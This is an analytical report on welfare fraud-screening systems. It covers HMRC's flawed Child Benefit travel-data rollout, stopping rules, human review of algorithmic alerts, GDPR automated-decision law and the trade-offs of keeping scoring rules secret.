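HMRC had planned to run the rollout with experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. In May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff at a workshop decided that the payroll check took too much judgement for newcomers. They moved it to the end of the process, when HMRC had already suspended the payments.

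The workshop also chose a new letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. Its form had 73 questions over 14 pages, up from 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC needed more information about people who might have kept their entitlement under the Brexit agreement, but it sent the long form to everyone who had travelled to those countries, including British citizens.

A third change happened by accident. In the pilot, the Home Office had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it looked back five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. It said nothing had looked wrong because the share of claims matched hadn't changed. The unchanged share is odd, because more people will have spent 12 weeks abroad at some point in five years than in one.

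The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred new enquiries a week and grew to several thousand a week. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Some had cancelled a trip, and others had flown out and come home by ferry or train, which the data didn't cover. Families in Northern Ireland had flown out, then returned through Dublin airport and crossed the land border. HMRC later found that 744 of the 826 claimants it had investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes a single mother in Yorkshire whom HMRC accused of moving to Spain. She had no passport and thought the letter was a scam until her payment failed to arrive.

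By April 2026 HMRC had found 9,010 people (38 percent) ineligible. Another 59 percent were eligible or cleared by a late payroll check, and 3 percent of cases were still open.

Dropping the payroll check can't explain the whole fall from the pilot. If we leave out the 5,327 people whom the late check cleared, as HMRC did when it calculated the 61 percent, about 49 percent of the rest were ineligible. HMRC thinks the main reason is that, once the problems emerged, it started letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. This probably let some ineligible people through. The five-year window must also have contributed, since it flagged some parents for absences that ended before their child was born. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

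### The missing controls

HMRC commissioned an internal audit, which reported in December 2025 that the programme had no senior responsible owner and that no committee was responsible for approving the move from pilot to rollout. Staff at the workshop felt entitled to make the changes themselves, and HMRC made no formal assessment of the risks. A simple assessment would have been easy, because the payroll check had cleared 13 percent of the cases in the auditors' count. Without the check, about 3,000 people in a rollout of this size could be expected to lose their payments needlessly, and the actual number was 5,327.

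An owner might also have asked whether the temporary staff could do an easier version of the check. When the problems emerged, HMRC trained them to do one, and by mid-November they had worked through the open cases. The Treasury minister told Parliament that HMRC had removed the check "to streamline the process" (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*), an explanation that omits the shortage of experienced staff.

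A cross-government board oversees this kind of data sharing. HMRC made its changes in May. In June it asked the board to recommend a rollout based on the pilot, and in July it got final approval without mentioning the changes. HMRC regarded the payroll check as an internal matter, and the rules didn't require it to report changes made after a pilot. The board says it would expect to hear about major changes, and it now checks once a year whether anything has changed. An annual check wouldn't have helped much, because HMRC opened all 23,794 enquiries in about three months.

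Better approval rules wouldn't have caught the five-year window, because nobody had decided on it. Somebody needed to compare the new data with the pilot's, for example by counting how many absences had started more than a year earlier. The long form should have been tested on claimants and reviewed by HMRC's own customer service specialists, but neither happened.

HMRC also couldn't have spotted the problem from the figures it tracked, which were ineligible claims and losses prevented. It had no targets for how it treated eligible claimants. Complaints about Child Benefit didn't rise, but phone calls did from early October, and by the middle of the month HMRC knew it had a problem. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. If the overall results apply to that week, about 3,000 of those people were eligible.

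### Why the published figures kept changing

The press reported several different results for the rollout in the months that followed. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later gave MPs corrected monthly figures, which look quite different from those in the press.

| Date of the count | Eligible, as published | Ineligible, as published | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
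| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | – | 2,500 | 600 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 1,019 | 10,800 | 1,000 |
| Mid-January 2026 (corrected figures: end of December) | 17,048 | about 1,100 | 12,800 | 1,000 |
| Mid-March 2026 (corrected figures: end of February) | 13,700 | 9,600 | 13,700 | 9,600 |

The November figures led to headlines that 63 percent of the families were innocent and only 4.3 percent ineligible. The share reported as innocent rose to almost 72 percent in January, as GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* reported.

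Most of the confusion came from the order in which HMRC closed cases. Staff could clear an eligible family quickly, with a payroll record or a phone call, but had to wait for people who didn't answer. By the end of December HMRC had finished 93 percent of the eligible cases but only 10 percent of the ineligible ones. The 4.3 percent was the 1,019 people found ineligible by then, out of a total of 23,794 that included 7,781 cases still open, so it was a poor guide to the final hit rate.

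HMRC had also miscounted. The number of eligible families fell from 17,048 to 13,700, and waiting for slow cases can't explain that drop. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter from Marks, HMRC had counted cases it had assessed but never opened.

The auditors' April figures are close to HMRC's. HMRC counts about 9,500 ineligible people for that month. The auditors count 9,010 because they treat as undecided 507 cases that HMRC reopened after a challenge. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, which announced the report, says that HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants. This undercounts the people affected because it leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, whose payments HMRC had also suspended.

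### The restart and HMRC's defence

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and started again in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month after that before it decides. HMRC has moved the payroll check back to the start of the process, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. It now asks for two pieces of evidence instead of four. When it restarted, it at first opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked how each was handled.

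Giving people a month to reply before suspending their payments costs little. The average family gets about £40 a week, so an extra month of payments to 9,010 ineligible claimants would have cost around £1.5 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. Suspending payments at once withheld about £2.4 million a month from the 14,156 people who were eligible or were cleared by the payroll check.

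HMRC has a reasonable case for the programme as a whole. Travel data let it contact fewer than 2 percent of claimants, whereas the alternative it considered was asking all of them to reconfirm regularly. It changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, apologised, and backdated the payments. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The National Audit Office severely criticised the management but said HMRC shouldn't be deterred from trying new methods.

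The savings estimate depends on guesses about the future. It assumes a saving of about £6,300 for each ineligible claimant, roughly three years of payments to an average family. HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years, or £73 million a year, although it had originally put the annual loss from claimants who had left the country at £10 million to £30 million. HMRC says the earlier estimate was conservative and ignored payments in later years. The forecast also predates the cost of correcting the rollout, and Marks now expects the savings to be lower than planned.

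By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. They were about 1 in 280 of those who were eligible or cleared. HMRC paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, yet it presents the payments as a sign that claimants suffered little.

Marks also reported that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650 of them, with almost half of those claimants ineligible. He compared this with 39 percent in the first rollout. This comparison again uses two different denominators, because the 39 percent includes people whom the payroll check cleared and the new figure doesn't. Without those people, the first rollout's figure was also about half. The new process treats people much better, but these numbers don't show that it selects them more accurately. The ineligible share could rise as more enquiries close, since ineligible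 cases took longer to close last time.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted fewer, better-chosen investigations. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and left out nationality, sex and age. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that had examined Rotterdam's model, studied Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in 2025.

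In tests on past cases, the first version of the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch applicants. The city changed how much weight each training case carried, and the gap shrank. In 2023 it tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the ones with errors, and the city dropped it.

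The reversal may have been partly chance. Even if a model were tested on 800 honest applicants in each of two groups, and wrongly flagged 10 percent of one and 14 percent of the other, the margin of error on the 4-point gap would be about 3 points. The training data could also have skewed the model, because caseworkers had chosen which past applications to investigate. The model was supposed to do better than caseworkers and hadn't, so Amsterdam could drop it without settling what caused the reversal. Caseworkers can be biased too, so dropping the model didn't make the process fair, but it avoided adding a second source of error for no benefit.

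HMRC's pilot couldn't have given such a clear answer, because it didn't include a random control group or a trial of a cheaper method on the same claims. The pilot also succeeded, which made it easier to assume that a changed version would succeed too.

### Writing a stopping rule

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will make the operator switch a system off. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, included one in its December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that from 2012 to 2020 the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble, and that staff followed, searched and accused customers because of false matches. It also alleged that in one five-day period the system raised more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, all for the same picture.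 Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tried the technology in a limited number of shops and ended the programme years earlier.

The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, but allowed other biometric security systems under strict conditions. Rite Aid had to test each system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, including for errors by race, sex and age. It also had to stop using any system for which it lacked reliable scientific evidence that the results were likely to be accurate.

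This makes the operator responsible for having the evidence. HMRC carried on until the phone calls and press reports showed that something was wrong. Under the Rite Aid terms, it would have needed evidence for the process it was running, but it had evidence only for the pilot.

The order's phrase "likely to be accurate" could still describe HMRC's pilot, where 39 percent of the people who lost their payments were eligible. A yearly test would also have missed the whole rollout. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so we can't learn how the order's terms would have worked in practice.

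A usable stopping rule needs a threshold and a sample size. In the pilot, 39 percent of suspended claimants were eligible, and chance alone could raise that share to about 45 percent in a batch of 300. HMRC could therefore have decided to stop if more than 45 percent of the first 300 people turned out to be eligible. In the full rollout, about 60 percent were eligible, and at that rate the share in a batch of 300 would almost never fall below 45 percent. HMRC opened 650 enquiries in the first two weeks of August. It could have had enough results by late September if it had waited for them before going from under 300 new cases a week to more than 1,400.

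The share cleared should be calculated from everyone in the batch, including people whose cases are still open. Apart from occasional corrections, that share can then only rise as staff finish more cases, so the rule won't stop a good system just because innocent people are cleared first. A rule based only on closed cases would have misfired badly, because 92 percent of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of November were eligible.

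Someone must be responsible for stopping the system, preferably someone who isn't also responsible for meeting the savings target. The rules for stopping it should also cover people already flagged. HMRC stopped opening enquiries in October, but existing suspensions stayed in place until staff cleared them, and about 1 in 14 eligible claimants waited until the new year or later.

The operator should also go back to a small batch whenever it changes who gets flagged, what happens to them or who does the checking. HMRC will soon have a chance to do this. Marks told MPs that it may extend the period in which it looks for absences, to make up for some of the lost savings. He promised safeguards, including one for people whose absence came before their claim. The safeguards sound sensible, but so did the original process, so it would be worth testing them on 300 cases first.

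### Claims against agencies and vendors

Few people have won compensation from the operator of a faulty screening system without a long legal fight. One possible route is a negligence claim, in which the person must show that the operator owed them a duty of care and harmed them by breaching it. Qian (2026), in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, argues that agencies should owe such a duty when they design and run welfare algorithms.

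The argument relies on two English cases. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their supervisors were in bed and damaged a yacht. The court treated the decision to run an open institution as policy, which judges are reluctant to question, but the failure to supervise the boys as an operational mistake. In *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972), a council inspector had approved a house with bad foundations, and the court held that because the council controlled building work, it had a duty to use that control carefully. Qian extends this reasoning to system design. On this view, HMRC's choice to use travel data would be policy, but dropping the payroll check and missing the five-year window would be operational.

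But the House of Lords later overruled *Dutton* on purely financial losses, and a suspended benefit is such a loss. English negligence law also doesn't usually compensate distress short of a psychiatric illness. Qian accepts that courts have become more cautious but argues that the older reasoning still suits a new problem. The judge in the class action over Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, doubted that the claimants could establish a duty of care, and the case settled without a ruling on it. Data protection law may be more promising in Britain, since it allows compensation for distress and requires organisations to keep personal data accurate.

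Suing the vendor is no easier. Gilman reports that in a case over Michigan's $47 million unemployment system, two contractors settled with four claimants for $120,000 and $60,000, and the court dismissed the state officials. Taxpayers are covering nearly all of the settlements, because the state agency agreed to pay $20 million in one class action and $55 million in another, which was still awaiting final approval in 2025.

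Contracts often protect vendors. According to the FTC's complaint, one of Rite Aid's suppliers disclaimed any warranty that its product was accurate. An agency with enough bargaining power could refuse such a clause and ask the vendor to guarantee a minimum hit rate, measured on a random sample, and to pay part of the compensation if the system falls short. A vendor would reasonably want the guarantee to lapse if the agency changed how it used the system. HMRC would have lost such a guarantee in May 2025, when the workshop moved the payroll check.

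## Having people review the alerts

HMRC's payroll check was a form of human review, and it helped because staff looked at records that the travel data didn't contain. Most operators promise a similar review. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. How much human review protects innocent people depends on how often the reviewers clear them.

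In the earlier example, a system that scores a million people flags 8,000 cheats and 49,500 honest people. If everyone flagged were refused, 86 percent of the refusals would be wrong. If reviewers refuse 80 percent of the flagged cheats and 5 percent of the flagged honest people, they refuse 6,400 cheats and 2,475 honest people, so 28 percent of the refusals are wrong. If they instead refuse 20 percent of the flagged honest people, 61 percent are wrong.

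### Why reviewers refuse too many people

Reviewers usually see only the cases that the system flagged, which makes it hard for them to learn which signs distinguish wrongdoers from honest people. Suppose a model flags many people who have recently moved house, and 60 percent of both the fraudsters and the honest people in a reviewer's pile have moved. A recent move then doesn't help the reviewer tell the two groups apart, because the model has already counted it. A reviewer who notices that most of the fraudsters moved may count it again as a warning sign, and so refuse more honest people for no good reason.

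Reviewers also hear about only some of their mistakes. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent claim, someone may discover it later, and the file will show who approved it. If a reviewer refuses an honest claimant who can't find a document and gives up, nothing in the file will show that the refusal was wrong. Suppose 20 percent of wrong approvals come to light but only 2 percent of wrong refusals, and a reviewer wants as few known mistakes as possible. Under the rule *H*/(*H* + *M*), that reviewer will refuse anyone with more than a 9 percent chance of guilt. If the operator rechecked a random fifth of refusals, about 22 percent of the wrong ones would come to light, and the reviewer's threshold would rise to about 52 percent.

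Because DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, a reviewer who refused everybody would make its model look perfect.

### How many minutes an alert gets

The number of reviewers an operator needs is

*N* = *A* × *t* / *W*,

where *A* is the number of alerts a day, *t* is the minutes spent on each, and *W* is the minutes a day that a reviewer can spend on cases. The 57,500 alerts in the example come to 230 per working day if they arrive over a year. With six hours a day for casework, the numbers look like this.

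| Minutes per alert | Reviewers needed | Staff time per cheat in the pile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 7 | 1.2 hours |
| 30 | 20 | 3.6 hours |
| 60 | 39 | 7.2 hours |

An operator often has a fixed number of reviewers, so the time available per alert depends on the threshold. Seven reviewers can spend almost 11 minutes on each alert if there are 230 a day. If the operator lowers the threshold and alerts rise to 400 a day, the reviewers have about 6 minutes for each. If they still take 10 minutes per alert, the backlog grows by 148 cases a day, and after four weeks nearly 3,000 people are waiting. Operators would do better to decide how long a proper review takes and then set the threshold to match. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has said in the press that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (Ford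 School, 2025).

Longer reviews are worth paying for if they prevent enough mistakes. Spending 30 minutes on each alert instead of 10 would take about 19,000 more staff hours a year. If that cut wrong refusals from 5 percent of honest people to 2 percent, 1,485 fewer people would be wrongly refused. Each wrong refusal avoided would take about 13 hours of staff time, or about £320 at £25 an hour. The average Universal Credit advance in 2024-25 was about £570, so the cost isn't unreasonable, but few operators know how many mistakes longer reviews would prevent.

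Online shops spend much less time on each case. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large retailer whose model approves the 82 percent of orders with low scores and rejects the 3 percent with very high ones. Fraud analysts review the rest, plus some that hand-written rules pick out. The data cover about 4,100 orders a day, of which around 600 fall in the band for review. In the experiment, analysts took an average of 79 seconds per order without seeing the score and 51 seconds with it. At those speeds, reviewing 600 orders takes about 13 hours without the score and under 9 with it.

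The averages include an assumed ten minutes for each order that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts passed on 5.9 percent of orders without the score and 2.2 percent with it, which accounts for about four fifths of the time saved. Asking for help less often is an improvement only if the analysts were right to be more confident.

### Do reviewers follow the machine?

*Automation bias* is the habit of following a machine's advice too readily. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may make it worse, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces it. The paper's own evidence is more encouraging. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault, and they were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had other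 information about each family, which gave them some basis for disagreeing with the scores.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested officials' use of algorithmic advice in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people considered a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to go along with a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made little difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

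The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor the ethnic difference. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade. The experiments also compared two sources of advice, so people could have trusted both too much.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether reviewers correct a system they know to be unfair. In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. A third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice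 from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned people using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair model's. The fair model reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias, partly because of the participants' own preferences.

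Some of this may have happened because following the generic model was a sensible way to earn more. The researchers paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and the generic model was more accurate on the training data, at about 92 percent compared with 85. But real reviewers also have an employer's interests to serve, and participants said in interviews that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A benefit agency that tells its staff only to stop fraud shouldn't expect them to correct its model's unfairness on their own. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

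A newer experiment at the University of Washington simulated advice from biased AI systems, with bias levels based on the team's earlier tests of three common AI systems. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, in four rounds with different advice. Four of the five had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants mirrored the bias in the advice. The size of these effects may not carry over to fraud review, where a reviewer decides whether to believe one person instead of choosing among applicants.

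### Telling reviewers why the system flagged someone

Explanations ought to help if reviewers follow bad advice because they can't see the reasons for it. Two trials tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real orders from the online retailer described above. The analysts first saw only the data on each order, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six features that had moved the score most. The researchers tried three popular methods for producing these lists.

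Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, used a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the trial with the real fraud rate among reviewed orders, 15 percent, and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. The ranges below cover the three explanation methods.

| Trial | What analysts saw | Decisions correct | Frauds caught | Honest orders refused | Seconds per order |
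|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| | Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| | Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Data only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 |
| | Data and score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 |
| | Data, score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 |

In the first trial, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them more accurate, and explanations only slowed them down. The second trial is a better guide because its mix of cases was realistic and its samples were larger.

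Accuracy is still a poor measure here. With 15 percent fraud, somebody who approved every order would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than any of the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue, valuing a missed fraud at three times the price of the order and a wrong refusal at 0.8 times, which implies refusing an order when the chance of fraud is above 21 percent. Mistakes lost the retailer 8.9 percent of its possible revenue when the analysts had the score, 9.5 percent when they did not, and 9.7 to 11.6 percent when they had explanations. None of these differences was statistically significant. If fraudulent and honest orders were the same size, approving everything would have lost about 13 percent, so the analysts did reduce losses.

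Analysts felt better informed with explanations, saying they were sure of 27 to 36 percent of their decisions, compared with 24 percent with the score alone. The researchers also tried deliberately useless explanations based on facts such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts reported less confidence in those, but their decisions were about as good. An operator that asks its reviewers whether they like the explanations could therefore get a misleading answer.

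Three analysts are too few for firm conclusions, and each set of 500 orders contained only about 75 frauds, so a ten-point difference in frauds caught could be due to chance. The analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the time saved by the score. But practice should also have made them faster with explanations, and they were slower.

A list of influential features may be the wrong kind of explanation. From "days since last purchase", an analyst can learn what affected the score but not what to do about it. If an alert notes that a claimant flew out in May with no recorded return, a reviewer can check that against payroll records. In follow-up interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions.

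### Hiding the model from the reviewer

For Universal Credit advances, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mixes control cases in with the ones its model refers to staff, which it says is meant to guard against human bias. It also doesn't show staff the risk rating or tell them that a model made the referral.

Reviewing cases without seeing the model's score or knowing which cases it picked should prevent some of the problems above. Reviewers then can't follow the score or be stricter with a case because the model picked it.

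But reviewers still know that each request was selected for checking. If they assume that most referrals are suspicious, they will be suspicious of the control cases too. Wrong refusals would then rise in both groups, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the problem.

Hiding the score from reviewers doesn't improve the evidence in the file either. Someone who has just left a partner and is sleeping on a friend's sofa may have no tenancy agreement, while a professional fraudster may have excellent forged papers. A reviewer who sees only the documents could easily refuse the first and approve the second. Giving the reviewer time to phone the friend might help.

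Mixing in random cases also makes fraud rarer among the cases reviewed, which can make reviewers miss more of it. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target object in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. A benefit agency could similarly plant old cases in which a thorough investigation has established the truth. If reviewers wrongly refused 15 of 300 planted honest claims, the agency could estimate its wrong refusal rate at about 5 percent, give or take 2.5 points.

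Reviewers who can't see the score lose useful information. If one request has a 40 percent chance of being fraudulent and another has 3 percent, it makes sense to spend longer on the first. As a compromise, reviewers could write down a provisional decision with reasons before seeing the score. They could then treat a high score as grounds to look for more evidence, but not to refuse the request. The operator would have a record of how often seeing the score changed a decision, and could check whether those changes were right.

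### When a person's involvement counts in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. European regulators say in their guidance that a token reviewer isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

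The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company replied that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Article 22 would have applied only to the lender, which couldn't have explained the score. A firm that sells fraud scores to banks could be in the same position as SCHUFA.

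The judgment also worries operators that use their own scores. In the minutes of its November 2025 meeting, CNAF's ethics working group warned that the French benefits fund's model could count as automated decision-making even though inspectors choose which files to check. As evidence of human judgement, the minutes record that inspectors left 37 percent of the highest-scoring files unchecked for a year under the old model. This is fairly weak evidence, since an office may not have enough inspectors to check every file and, according to the minutes, inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1 percent. Evidence that inspectors set aside particular files for good reasons would be more convincing. Whether selection for a check affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply is a separate question.

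In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and not telling drivers enough about it. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber suspended accounts when its systems flagged possible fraud, such as an apparent detour to inflate the fare. Drivers with low customer ratings could also lose their accounts temporarily or, according to the authority, permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, says these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

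Uber says it strongly disagrees with the fine and has appealed, and there is no final ruling yet. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) reports Uber's defence that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivations at all. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, the relevant group for a screening system.

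If the decision survives the appeal, operators that freeze accounts first and review later will have a problem under Article 22. A reviewer who restores an account after three days can't give the driver those days' work back. An operator could review alerts before freezing accounts, or respond with something milder, such as holding the disputed fare. It could also argue that a freeze is too brief or small to be significant. That may be true of a one-day delay to a benefit advance, but it is harder to say of a freeze that stops a driver's whole income.

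The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. DWP says that a person makes every payment decision about advances, although according to its own record some requests are "approved automatically". Automatic approvals harm nobody, so what matters is how much real judgement goes into the refusals.

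Laws like these can be easy to satisfy without protecting anyone. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 of which restrict decisions made solely by a machine, and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. The hotline in Allegheny County and HMRC's payroll check suggest that his conclusion is too pessimistic about reviewers who have good independent information, but it fits much of the experimental evidence.

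Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and then get public, democratic approval before starting. Full public approval may be too slow for a fraud filter that changes every month, but the evidence would be easier to provide. Before launch, an agency could take several hundred cases it has already investigated thoroughly, give some reviewers the file and the score and others only the file, and publish how many honest people each group refused.

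## Deciding what stays secret and who may inspect it instead

Few operators publish figures like those. Most say little about how their systems work because they expect cheats to exploit the details. That worry is sometimes justified, depending on what a cheat could do with the information. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the information from a regulator or a judge.

### The case for secrecy

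The system described earlier scores a million people and flags 8,000 of the 10,000 cheats, along with 49,500 honest people. If its rules leak and half of the cheats it would have caught change their claims to get past it, it will catch only 4,000. Honest people have no reason to study the rules, so it will still flag the same 49,500 of them, and the hit rate will fall from 14 percent to about 7. To catch as many cheats as before, the operator would have to flag more people, most of them honest, so innocent people also have some interest in keeping the rules secret.

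Fraud models are also unusually easy to game. A model learns whatever distinguished last year's cheats, and much of that is incidental to the fraud, like the time of day when a gang sends in its claims, so cheats can change it without losing anything. One person who works this out can sell the answer to hundreds of others, and the operator may not notice because it mostly learns which claims are fraudulent by investigating the ones the model flags.

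Most honest people would gain little from a list of the model's coefficients. Someone flagged because of an out-of-date payroll record needs to know that the record is wrong, and the operator can tell them without revealing how much weight the model gives that record.

### When knowing the rule helps a cheat

The standard way to analyse this comes from *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. The operator chooses a scoring rule that everybody sees. Each person then changes their data if a better result is worth more to them than the effort and expense of the change. For example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books.

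In a made-up example, an agency gets 10,000 requests for benefit advances of £570 each, 200 of them from cheats. Staff refuse 80 percent of the cheats they review, so avoiding a flag is worth about £456 to a cheat. The agency is considering three warning signs.

| Warning sign | Cost to a cheat of avoiding it | Flagged if secret | Flagged if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent between midnight and 5 a.m. | Nothing | 120 cheats, 490 honest | No cheats, up to 490 honest |
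| Bank account already used for other claims | £600 for a fresh account | 80 cheats, 20 honest | 80 cheats, 20 honest |
| Payroll records show a full-time job | The wage | 50 cheats, 49 honest | 50 cheats, about 10 honest |

If the agency reveals that it flags requests sent at night, cheats will send theirs in the morning, and the agency will be left checking honest people who apply at night. Revealing a sign that cheats can avoid only by opening a new account makes no difference, because a new account costs them more than it is worth. Revealing that it flags claims of recent job loss helps the agency, because someone who has just lost a job can attach a letter from the old employer before being flagged, while a cheat who still has the job can't.

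Whether it is safe to disclose the bank account variable depends on the price of a fresh account and the size of the payment. If fresh accounts cost £300, every cheat would buy one. If the payment were a £5,000 tax refund, a cheat would pay £600 for one. So an operator can't permanently sort its variables into safe and unsafe, and it needs some idea of what criminals pay for things like bank accounts.

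The operator can also choose a rule that still works when people try to game it. Suppose it flags anyone whose bank account is less than three months old, and cheats can rent older accounts for £100 per month of age. If a cheat will pay up to £400, they can beat the rule for £300. If the operator moves the cut-off to five months, beating the rule costs £500 and cheats would not pay that, even if the rule is public. But the operator then also flags honest people whose accounts are between three and five months old. Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt (2019) found in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that the better an operator guards against gaming, the more it burdens people who deserved a good result anyway.

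All of this assumes that a secret rule stays secret, but a professional can learn a good deal about it by trial and error. A gang could send five requests at night and five in the morning. If staff refuse four of the first group and none of the second, the gang has learned the rule and missed out on only a few advances. A real model with dozens of variables would take many more attempts, but a gang has many claims to send in, while an honest person makes one and learns nothing. Secrecy probably works best against amateurs, who would cheat if someone gave them instructions but won't run experiments.

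People can't game random checks, because nothing they change affects whether they are selected. An operator can therefore announce the checks, which may deter more people.

### When secrecy causes the false alarms

Suppose that 6 percent of the 9,800 honest claimants, or 588 people, gave the agency an account too new to pass the five-month rule, and that two thirds of them also have an account old enough to pass. If the agency publishes the rule, 392 people switch accounts and it flags the other 196. If it keeps the rule secret, it flags all 588. Secrecy therefore adds 392 false alarms without catching any more cheats, because none of them would find it worth paying for a five-month-old account even if they knew the rule.

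Ghalme, Nair, Eilat and colleagues (2021) call this sort of loss the *price of opacity* in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. In their model, people don't know the rule and have to guess it from the results that others got. The operator designed the rule assuming that people would respond to it correctly, so their wrong guesses lead to mistakes that publishing the rule would have avoided. Ghalme and colleagues show, partly with loan data, that there can be many of these mistakes even when people's guesses are close to the truth.

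Their result is about rules that the operator has already made robust to gaming. It doesn't apply to the rule about requests at night, which works only while nobody knows it. Publishing a rule also helps honest people only if they find out about it, and few claimants read technical documents. The agency could instead use the form to ask for an account that the claimant has had for at least five months.

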